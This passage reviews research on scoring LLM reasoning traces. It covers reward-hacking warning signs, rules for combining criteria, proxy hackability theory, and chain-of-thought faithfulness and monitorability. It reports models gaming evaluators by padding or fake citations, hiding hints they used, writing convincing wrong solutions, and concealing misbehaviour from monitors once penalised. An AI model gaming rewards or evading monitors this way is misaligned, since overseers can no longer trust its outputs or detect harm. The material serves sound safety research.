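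A check on the form of citations failed for a different reason. It accepted any bare case name in which each party's name had at least three characters. All 12 case names in the trained model's responses on the smaller test set passed, including five appearances of "Boxx v. Long". Sahoo and Shenk recommend looking citations up in a database of cases instead.

In general, a check must not measure the same features that the reward does. A developer can test this by adding the rewarded features to some ordinary traces without improving them. If the check's score rises, the check isn't independent of the reward. The precision reward in the factuality experiments didn't measure relevance, which is why the win rate revealed answers that had drifted off topic. But when the reward depends partly on correct answers, rising accuracy is weak evidence that the steps have improved.

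Even when the reward does not include correct answers, accuracy may rise for reasons unrelated to what the score measures. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites evidence that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models do not. A short comparison run with a random reward shows how much of a gain can be attributed to the score.

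### Afterwards: read samples and change the evaluator

Reading traces can reveal tricks that nobody thought to measure. The sample should include random traces as well as high-scoring ones. If a trick appears in 10% of traces, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one example. Reading high-scoring traces with wrong answers is usually the quickest way to find out what the evaluator wrongly accepts.

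The final evaluator should come from a different model family if possible. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* argues that a model cannot exploit another family's biases as easily as its own. A different family is not enough if the old and new evaluators follow the same procedure, as the two versions of VeriScore did, or learned from the same labels. The new evaluator also stops being independent once a developer uses it to pick checkpoints or adjust the reward, so it is sensible to reserve one for the final check.

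### Warning signs

Some failures are visible in ordinary training logs. In *ScalePRM* (2025), two kinds of reward model gave the maximum reward within 50–100 updates when the answer's format was unrestricted. With a third, training progressed smoothly until update 400, then suddenly collapsed. Adding step scores to the reward made the number of steps rise along with the reward, and another method produced single-step solutions.

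| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing moves the score as much as a false step does | The evaluator mostly measures style |
| The score rises while the independent measure stays level or falls | Optimisation has passed the useful range, so return to an earlier checkpoint |
| The reward reaches its maximum very early | Some trivial output earns full marks |
| The number of steps rises with the reward | The model is padding its traces |
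| Traces shrink to one step | The scoring rule favours having fewer steps to get wrong |
| The model adds another solution after its answer | The format rules are too loose |
| Responses reach the length limit and fewer contain an answer | The reward pays for length, which pushes the answer out |
| The reward and a diagnostic both reach their ceilings | They probably share a feature |
| Accuracy rises just as much with a random reward | The score did not cause the gain |
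| The training evaluator's score rises but a new evaluator's does not | The model has learned the first evaluator's quirks |

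## Combining several criteria

Factuality, validity, coherence and utility scores each miss failures that another would catch, so developers often measure several and combine them. The rule for combining them needs as much thought as the scores, because two reasonable rules can rank the same two traces in opposite orders.

### Five rules for the same two traces

Suppose trace A scores 0.9 for factuality, validity and coherence but 0.2 for utility, while trace B scores 0.7 on all four.

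| Rule | Trace A | Trace B | Winner | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 2.9 | 2.8 | A | An equal gain elsewhere makes up for any loss |
| Product | 0.146 | 0.240 | B | Doubling one score makes up for halving another |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.7 | B | Nothing makes up for a low score |
| Pass marks of 0.6 on the first three, then highest utility | 0.2 | 0.7 | B | Nothing makes up for a fail, and extra marks above a pass are worthless |
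| Profile with no total | four scores | four scores | none | The reader decides |

A small change in the weights can reverse the sum's ranking. A wins only while utility has less than two sevenths of the total weight, or about 0.286, and equal weights give it 0.25. Rankings of whole models can reverse in the same way. The sum also depends on how widely each score varies. If an evaluator gives almost every trace between 0.85 and 0.95 for coherence, coherence will hardly affect the ranking, whatever its assigned weight.

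A given increase in score raises the product most when it is in the weakest criterion. Raising A's utility from 0.2 to 0.3 increases its product by half, whereas raising its factuality from 0.9 to 1 increases it by a ninth. But if one evaluator mistakenly gives a 0, the product is 0 even for an otherwise good trace. The minimum depends only on the lowest score. It also requires comparable scales, since a 0.7 for validity counts the same as a 0.7 for utility.

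With pass marks, the result depends on where the thresholds are set. If they rise from 0.6 to 0.8, only A passes, and it wins despite its utility of 0.2. A profile avoids all these choices, but it ranks two traces only when one is at least as good on every criterion. That is enough for a report, but selecting a trace or computing a reward requires one of the other rules.

### The Filtered Reasoning Score

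Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, combined four criteria by averaging them with equal weights. GPT-4o-mini reads the question, the trace and the correct answer, then gives a mark from 1 to 5 on each of four scales:

- consistency, which the rubric labels "faithfulness" and which means no contradictions or unjustified leaps
- coherence, meaning a smooth progression from step to step
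- utility, meaning that each step contributes and the calculations are correct
- factuality, meaning accurate statements that fit the question

Like any sum, the average has the weakness that high marks can hide a low one. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 100, marks of 5, 5, 5 and 1 give 75, the same as a 4 on every criterion.

"Filtered" in the name means that only the most confident traces count. Pathak and colleagues argue that deployed systems often act on the model's most confident output, so an average over all traces misrepresents what users see. They sample 16 traces per question and measure each trace's confidence as the average probability of its least likely 10% of tokens. They then pool the traces from a benchmark, keep the most confident 10% and have the judge mark a sample of 50.

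They tested nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks. The table shows four of the models, with ranks among all nine in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy | Score, most confident half | Score, most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% (1st) | 67.5 | 68.1 (7th) |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9% (2nd) | 81.5 | 69.7 (6th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 68.2% (3rd) | 85.7 | 88.5 (1st) |
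| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 42.9% (8th) | 72.2 | 79.9 (2nd) |

Answer accuracy can miss flaws in a trace. Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident traces had the highest answer accuracy of any model's, at 79.3%, but many contained a short correct solution followed by thousands of characters that repeated a promise to produce the answer. This repetition raised the confidence measure because repeated words are easy to predict, but the judge marked the traces down.

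The filter probably explains more of these reversals than the four criteria do. The small DeepSeek model rises from eighth to second, but it was already third for accuracy on its most confident tenth of traces. Pathak and colleagues also scored the mathematics traces with the Math-Shepherd PRM. Its ranking of the models had almost no correlation with theirs across all traces (0.15), but the correlation was 0.78 on the most confident tenth. They conclude that the filter, rather than the choice of scorer, makes the score informative about confident outputs.

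The score also predicted whether choosing a model's most confident trace would give better reasoning than choosing one at random, with a correlation of 0.49 across 54 pairs of model and benchmark. The correlation fell to 0.37 when a judge from another model family graded the outcome. Some correlation is built in, because the score and the outcome both measure the quality of confident traces.

### Whether one judge gives four measurements

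Across the same 54 pairs, the consistency, coherence and utility marks correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.98, but factuality correlated with them at only 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by consistency alone gave nearly the same order as the full score, with a correlation of 0.994. An equally weighted average of the four criteria therefore behaves more like two measurements than four, and effectively gives three quarters of the weight to a general impression of logical quality.

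One explanation is that the three qualities really are correlated on these benchmarks, most of which involve arithmetic. Another is a halo effect, in which the judge forms one overall impression and repeats it on each scale. The rubric makes this likely, because a single bad step can lower the utility score for a wrong calculation, the consistency score for an unjustified leap and the coherence score for a missing connection. The judge also gives all four scores in one reply, after seeing the correct answer.

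The correlations may still overstate how redundant the scales are for single traces, because they compare model averages, and a weak model tends to have low averages on every scale. In extreme cases, the scales can give the same trace very different scores. Two of the published repetitive traces from Phi-4-Reasoning got 5 for factuality and no more than 2 on any other scale.

The comparison with human annotators does not settle the question. Ten annotators marked 500 traces, and the judge came within one point of them on 78% of the marks, but two people choosing marks from 1 to 5 at random would do so 52% of the time. The overall correlation with the annotators was a respectable 0.73, but it pools the four scales, so it doesn't show that the judge can tell them apart. A more direct test would be to damage one quality at a time and check whether only the matching mark falls. Asking for each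 mark in a separate call would also reduce any halo effect.

### Holding accuracy above a floor

Pass marks can also guide training. In *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten traces without reducing accuracy. With a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity, a model could raise its score by shortening its responses even if more of its answers were wrong. Their algorithm instead compares the model's accuracy on each batch of questions with that of a frozen copy of the original model. If the model's accuracy is lower by more than a small tolerance, the update rewards only correct answers. Otherwise, it rewards only shorter responses. A second stage raises accuracy while holding length near the level already reached.

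| Model and training | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B, original | 84.8% | 3,428 |
| The same, with a self-adjusting weight on accuracy | 82.3% | 2,461 |
| The same, with ShorterBetter, a rival method | 76.9% | 1,750 |
| The same, with constraint-rectified training | 85.4% | 2,499 |
| Qwen3-4B, original | 65.8% | 2,473 |
| The same, with constraint-rectified training | 63.0% | 1,361 |

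Averaged over GSM8K and MATH-500, the DeepSeek model's responses became 27% shorter with no loss of accuracy. Qwen3-4B's became 45% shorter, but its accuracy fell by 2.8 points, so a floor enforced on training batches did not fully hold on test questions. The floor also applies only to average accuracy. Among the GSM8K problems on which the DeepSeek model's responses became shorter, accuracy fell on 20% and rose on 24%. Wu and colleagues' phrase "correctness guarantees" is too strong for these results.

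Their floor used a reliable answer checker. A floor on a PRM score would be only as reliable as the PRM, and the model would need to exploit the PRM's errors only enough to reach the floor. A developer who sets a floor of 0.7 for validity should also expect the model to end up near 0.7, even if it began at 0.9, because the rule lets the model trade any validity above the floor for gains on other criteria.

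### What an extra criterion adds

Adding a criterion blocks some ways of earning an undeserved score. For example, the relevance term in the factuality reward blocked undeserved credit for off-topic facts. Keeping only the step labels on which rollouts and a judge agree is a similar idea.

Combining evaluators helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose 10% of traces are sound and two evaluators each pass every sound trace and 30% of the unsound ones. With one evaluator, 27% of passing traces are sound. If the evaluators' errors are independent, requiring both to pass a trace cuts the false-pass rate to 9%, and 55% of passing traces are sound. If they make the same errors, the second evaluator adds nothing. Three scales scored by one judge may share most of their errors. Training a model to pass both evaluators can reduce the benefit even when their errors are independent,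 by making traces that fool both more common.

A second problem, Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, is that effort shifts away from qualities that no criterion covers. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people with several tasks shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure.

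In Wang and Huang's model, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, with diminishing returns on each. The evaluation and what the developer wants both influence its behaviour, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the evaluation's share. If w is a quality's true importance and r is its weight in the score, the system acts as if a scored quality had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an omitted one had weight (1 − λ)w. They prove that omitted qualities get less effort than is ideal and that overall quality is lower than it could be.

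For example, suppose validity, coherence and utility matter equally, λ is 0.5, all the weights w and r are 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it.

| What the evaluation scores | Effort on validity | Effort on coherence | Effort on utility | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 67% | 17% | 17% | 1.63 |
| Validity and coherence | 44% | 44% | 11% | 1.67 |
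| All three (the ideal) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.73 |

Adding coherence to the score improves the total, but utility, which the evaluation still omits, gets even less effort than before.

The proof is sound, but it only compares an omitted quality with its ideal level, not with its level before training, so the quality could still improve as the model becomes more capable. Wang and Huang also accept that work on one quality can benefit another, which weakens the effect, and they leave experiments to future work. They further claim that a single total gives the system only one dimension of feedback, which is hard to reconcile with their own model, where the scored qualities enter as a weighted sum. A total can respond to four criteria at once, although it doesn't show which changed.

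### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Even if we could measure every quality perfectly, we would still have to choose how to weight them. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimise, no matter how the optimisation proceeds. They compare policies, which give the probability of each action in each situation. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the expected proxy score while lowering the expected true reward.

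Their main theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It applies when the available policies include every small variation on at least one of them. If neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant across those policies, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does. The result still holds when only policies with nearly the best proxy score are considered.

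Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Unless the weights of two such sums are proportional, some small change in the policy will raise one sum and lower the other. Suppose true quality is half validity and half utility, and a developer measures both perfectly but weights them 0.6 and 0.4. A change that raises validity by 0.10 and lowers utility by 0.12 then raises the score by 0.012 but lowers true quality by 0.010.

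Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot either cleans or skips each of three rooms, which its owner values equally. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though this ignores the kitchen, but rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then beats cleaning the other two rooms. Skalse and colleagues stated that any finite set has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as two of its policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, do not all lie on one line. Two policies are therefore not enough, because a proxy that ranks one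 above the other can only match the true ranking or reverse it.

The policies a language model can reach fall between a finite set and the set of all policies. There are infinitely many because the model's probabilities can vary continuously, but they are only a small part of all possible policies because the model has far fewer weights than there are partial texts it might have to continue. The main theorem does not directly cover such a set, and Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets outside the theorem allow useful unhackable proxies while others don't. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a score that is safe under unlimited optimisation, but it does not prove that any particular score will fail.

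### How much agreement is enough

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. A tiny disagreement between the proxy and the true reward counts as much as a disastrous one, even if training would never find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also describes the condition as too restrictive, and instead examines whether optimising a reasonable proxy leads to low true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two policies, the optimised one and a reference, and proves that its repaired proxy is not hackable between them. This guarantee is much weaker, but it concerns the change a developer actually makes.

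For most purposes, a proxy only has to be reliable over the range of optimisation applied to it. A total that ranks sixteen ordinary attempts well may be good enough for best-of-16, even if thousands of training updates would make it unreliable. The range can be wider than it looks. Akhbari points out that a search with several rounds of selection should be measured by the total number of candidates scored, so ten rounds of 100 create 1,000 chances for the score to overrate a candidate.

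The combined score cannot show when optimisation has left the safe range. If training moves a model from traces like B to traces like A, the score rises from 2.8 to 2.9 while utility falls from 0.7 to 0.2. Training plots should therefore show each criterion separately, along with at least one quality that the score omits, because Wang and Huang's model predicts that omitted qualities will be neglected most.

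## Deciding whether to train on the reasoning at all

A trace can do well on all four criteria and still not show how the model got its answer, since a model can recall an answer and then write a flawless calculation for it. This is a serious problem for a developer who reads an agent's traces to find out whether it is about to do something harmful, but not for a teacher who wants a worked solution. Training can change what the traces reveal, so much of the argument over training on them is about which of these readers matters more.

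### Testing faithfulness

Faithfulness can only be tested indirectly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the trace (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

One kind of test alters the trace to see whether the answer changes. In the pens problem, a tester could change the 12 in the first step to 14 and let the model continue. If the model answers 6, it used the altered number. If it still answers 8, the test doesn't show whether the model ignored the trace or read it carefully and silently corrected the mistake.

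Cutting the trace short, as Yu and colleagues did to measure causal importance, avoids this problem. But a high value shows only that the answer depends on the text, not that it depends on what the text means. Nwadike and colleagues explain why the two can differ. A single pass through a network has a fixed depth, so a model cannot carry out a search of unpredictable length unless it writes something down and reads it back. The trace therefore gives the model extra computation as well as a place to explain its answer.

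Planted hints test whether a trace omits something that influenced the answer. The tester adds a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to C. A faithful trace would mention the remark. If the model switches on 40 questions and mentions the remark on 10 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%. Some answers also change when a model tries the same question twice. If 5 of the 40 switches would have happened without the remark, and none of those 5 traces mentions it, the corrected rate is 10 out of 35, or 29%.

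Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Outcome training raised the disclosure rate at first, but the rate levelled off far below 100%.

These percentages are probably too pessimistic for harder tasks. Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write it down, but it may be unable to carry out a plan with many steps without writing. Emmons and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which models struggled to evade monitors when the task was hard enough to require written reasoning. Hint tests also cover only the cues that someone thought to plant, and a model's mention of a hint doesn't show that the hint changed its answer.

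### Legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore measure a more modest property than faithfulness, which is whether a person could monitor a model by reading its traces. They score two conditions for this from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question can follow the reasoning unaided. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's answer.

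An LLM judge gives both scores. It scores only traces that led to correct answers, because a model that fails a hard question often writes confused text, and including that text would make the scores reflect ability as well as transparency. The questions must also be hard enough that the model needs to reason in writing. The judge's prompt includes worked examples in which a model is asked, in English, for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, and correctly answers 5.

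| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full derivation in English | 4 | 4 |
| Full derivation in German | 0 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, but no mention of Pythagoras' theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only the last calculation, √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A story about clouds shaped like the sums | 2 | 2 |
| Full derivation, then a switch to a wrong formula that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The last trace ends at 2.92 although the model answers 5, so it can hardly be a complete account of what produced the answer. It gets full marks for coverage because a monitor can find the necessary reasoning in it. This rule is sensible for monitoring, but it means that coverage cannot be used to measure faithfulness. The flawless calculation after a recalled answer would get full marks too. A model that says it guessed on a multiple-choice question also gets 4 for coverage. Emmons and colleagues recommend checking that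 such claims are rare, since a false one would pass.

Researchers tested the judge by deliberately damaging good traces. Encoding the text, translating it into a fictional language or swapping in nonsense words reduced legibility to between 0 and 50%, while undamaged traces scored close to 100%. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage but often left legibility high. These results are good evidence that the judge detects crude damage, but weaker evidence that it detects subtle gaps, because a capable judge may fill in a missing step without accounting for human readers who could not.

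They then scored five models on difficult benchmarks, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and then with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives each score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility, Pro | Coverage, Pro | Legibility, Flash | Coverage, Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 96.2 |
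| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 94.0 |

Changing the judge lowered Qwen3's legibility score by 3.7 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models under the first judge, although Emmons and colleagues see no substantial difference between the two judges. A developer who tracks these scores across model versions should therefore keep the judge and its prompt fixed, or rescore the old traces whenever either changes.

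Scores are so close to the maximum that the measures can show a decline but hardly any improvement. This suits the use Emmons and colleagues propose, which is a check before deployment that takes few resources and shows developers how design decisions affect monitoring. They don't present the measures as a substitute for tests against a model that is trying to evade its monitor. They also advise against training on the measures, citing Goodhart's law, and a model that already scores 99% would gain very little from such training anyway. Outsiders cannot apply the measures to a commercial model whose developer publishes only summaries, because the measures require the raw trace.

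### Reporting, selecting or rewarding

Scoring traces only for reporting doesn't change how the model writes them. If coverage falls after a change of architecture or a longer run of reinforcement learning, the developer learns something about that change. But measuring a trace does not improve it, and acting on the measurement brings back some optimization pressure. Suppose a developer measures coverage at five equally good checkpoints, with a standard error of 0.4 points, and releases the one with the highest score. On average, that score will overstate the checkpoint's coverage by about half a point. This bias is small, but several of the models in the table differ by no more than that.

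Selecting traces has a direct benefit. Lightman and colleagues showed that a good evaluator can find correct solutions that majority voting misses. Selection doesn't change the model, but it changes which traces people see. A developer who also uses traces for monitoring should run the monitor on all sixteen candidates in best-of-16, because the fifteen discarded ones are equally good evidence of how the model behaves. The arguments about rewards also apply to filtering training data, because the model learns from the filtered data.

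Of these uses, only a reward directly teaches a model to write better traces, but the score then stops being independent evidence about them. Penalising traces that a monitor flags can stop signs of misbehaviour from appearing in them without stopping the misbehaviour. A developer who depends on monitoring therefore has a strong reason to keep the monitor's output out of the reward, even if other trace rewards turn out to be harmless.

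A developer who starts by only reporting the score can add it to the reward later, but undoing the effects of that reward may mean going back to an earlier checkpoint and repeating the training.

### What developers have done

DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning; it is hard to judge whether a step is correct without human labels, which do not scale; and a trained evaluator leads to reward hacking and then needs retraining. DeepSeek acknowledged that PRMs are useful for ranking finished responses, so it objected more to training on step scores than to using them to select responses.

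DeepSeek nevertheless rewarded one property of the trace, the share of words in the intended language, because R1's precursor often mixed languages. The reward lowered accuracy slightly, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the traces easier to read. It did not eliminate the mixing, since Emmons and colleagues' judge still found occasional switches to Chinese. A language reward is much narrower than a PRM score because it does not depend on which ideas the model writes down. DeepSeek's reward could still have affected faithfulness, which accuracy and readability do not measure.

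OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, gives initial guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a large reinforcement-learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines also call for graders to penalise models that exploit the training environment. A grader that cannot see the reasoning would have to recognise the exploit from the model's actions and results. OpenAI expects its guidelines to change, and because they are recommendations, they do not show how any particular model was trained.

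A developer can keep traces away from graders and still measure them. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that during training and before deployment it evaluates monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It has also added monitorability results to the system cards of earlier models, including o3 and GPT-5, and released data and code so that other developers can report their own. Some of the tests rely on private data, so outsiders can repeat only part of the suite.

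These measurements matter because traces may become less informative even if nobody rewards them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Another OpenAI paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, November 2026), is more pessimistic. It uses two proxies for monitorability, which are how well a model performs without writing a trace and how far it can control what it writes. Models that predicted text better before any further training also reasoned better without a trace, and both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. The paper concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

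The two findings are compatible because the earlier one is about how well monitors worked on the models of the time, while the later one is a forecast from proxies that the team calls imperfect. The first proxy also complicates the use of legibility and coverage, which are meaningful only on tasks that require a reasoning trace. As models learn to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, developers will have to keep replacing the test questions with harder ones, and scores from different years will be harder to compare.

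### The case for rewarding traces

Leaving reasoning traces unscored does not guarantee that they will be readable or sound. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used school mathematics problems and found that training only for correct answers can make solutions harder to check. Their remedy was to reward solutions that a smaller model could verify.

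The method trains a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It rewards a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier then trains on solutions from both provers, and the cycle repeats. Over the course of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

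The human results are the most persuasive part because no human judgment entered the reward. They show that rewarding checkable solutions can help readers, at least on problems of this difficulty. But the solution may not reflect what produced the answer, and the sneaky prover is evidence that a model can also learn to write wrong solutions that people find convincing.

Yu and colleagues built on this work with their sufficiency reward, which they weighted equally with the reward for a correct answer. Causal importance generally rose with sufficiency, apparently because the model began writing intermediate results and using them. The reward did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right, because rewarding clearer traces does not teach a model how to solve the problem.

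These experiments and Kim and Yang's accuracy gain from rewarding TRACE make a reasonable case for some trace rewards in small models on problems with checkable answers. None of them tested whether a monitor could still detect misbehaviour after training. The case is therefore strongest for a model such as a mathematics tutor, where readers want a clear solution and nobody relies on the trace to reveal a hidden aim. It is much weaker for an agent with access to tools, because the trace may be a developer's earliest warning of misbehaviour.

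A developer can also improve traces without scoring them during reinforcement learning. For example, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on the reasoning alone, without the final answer, before outcome training. This still trains the model on reasoning, but on a fixed set of examples, so the model has no score to exploit as it changes. Starting with good traces seems to matter more generally. Across the 40 tasks, sufficiency before outcome training correlated at 0.62 with sufficiency afterwards, and the same correlation for causal importance was 0.40.

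Another option is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. OpenAI found that this can match the performance of a larger model at low reasoning effort while being easier to monitor, though each answer takes more computation. If the goal is to help readers, a developer can instead reward the explanation in the final response and leave the reasoning trace unscored. The same weights produce both texts, however, so measuring the traces before and after training would still be worthwhile.
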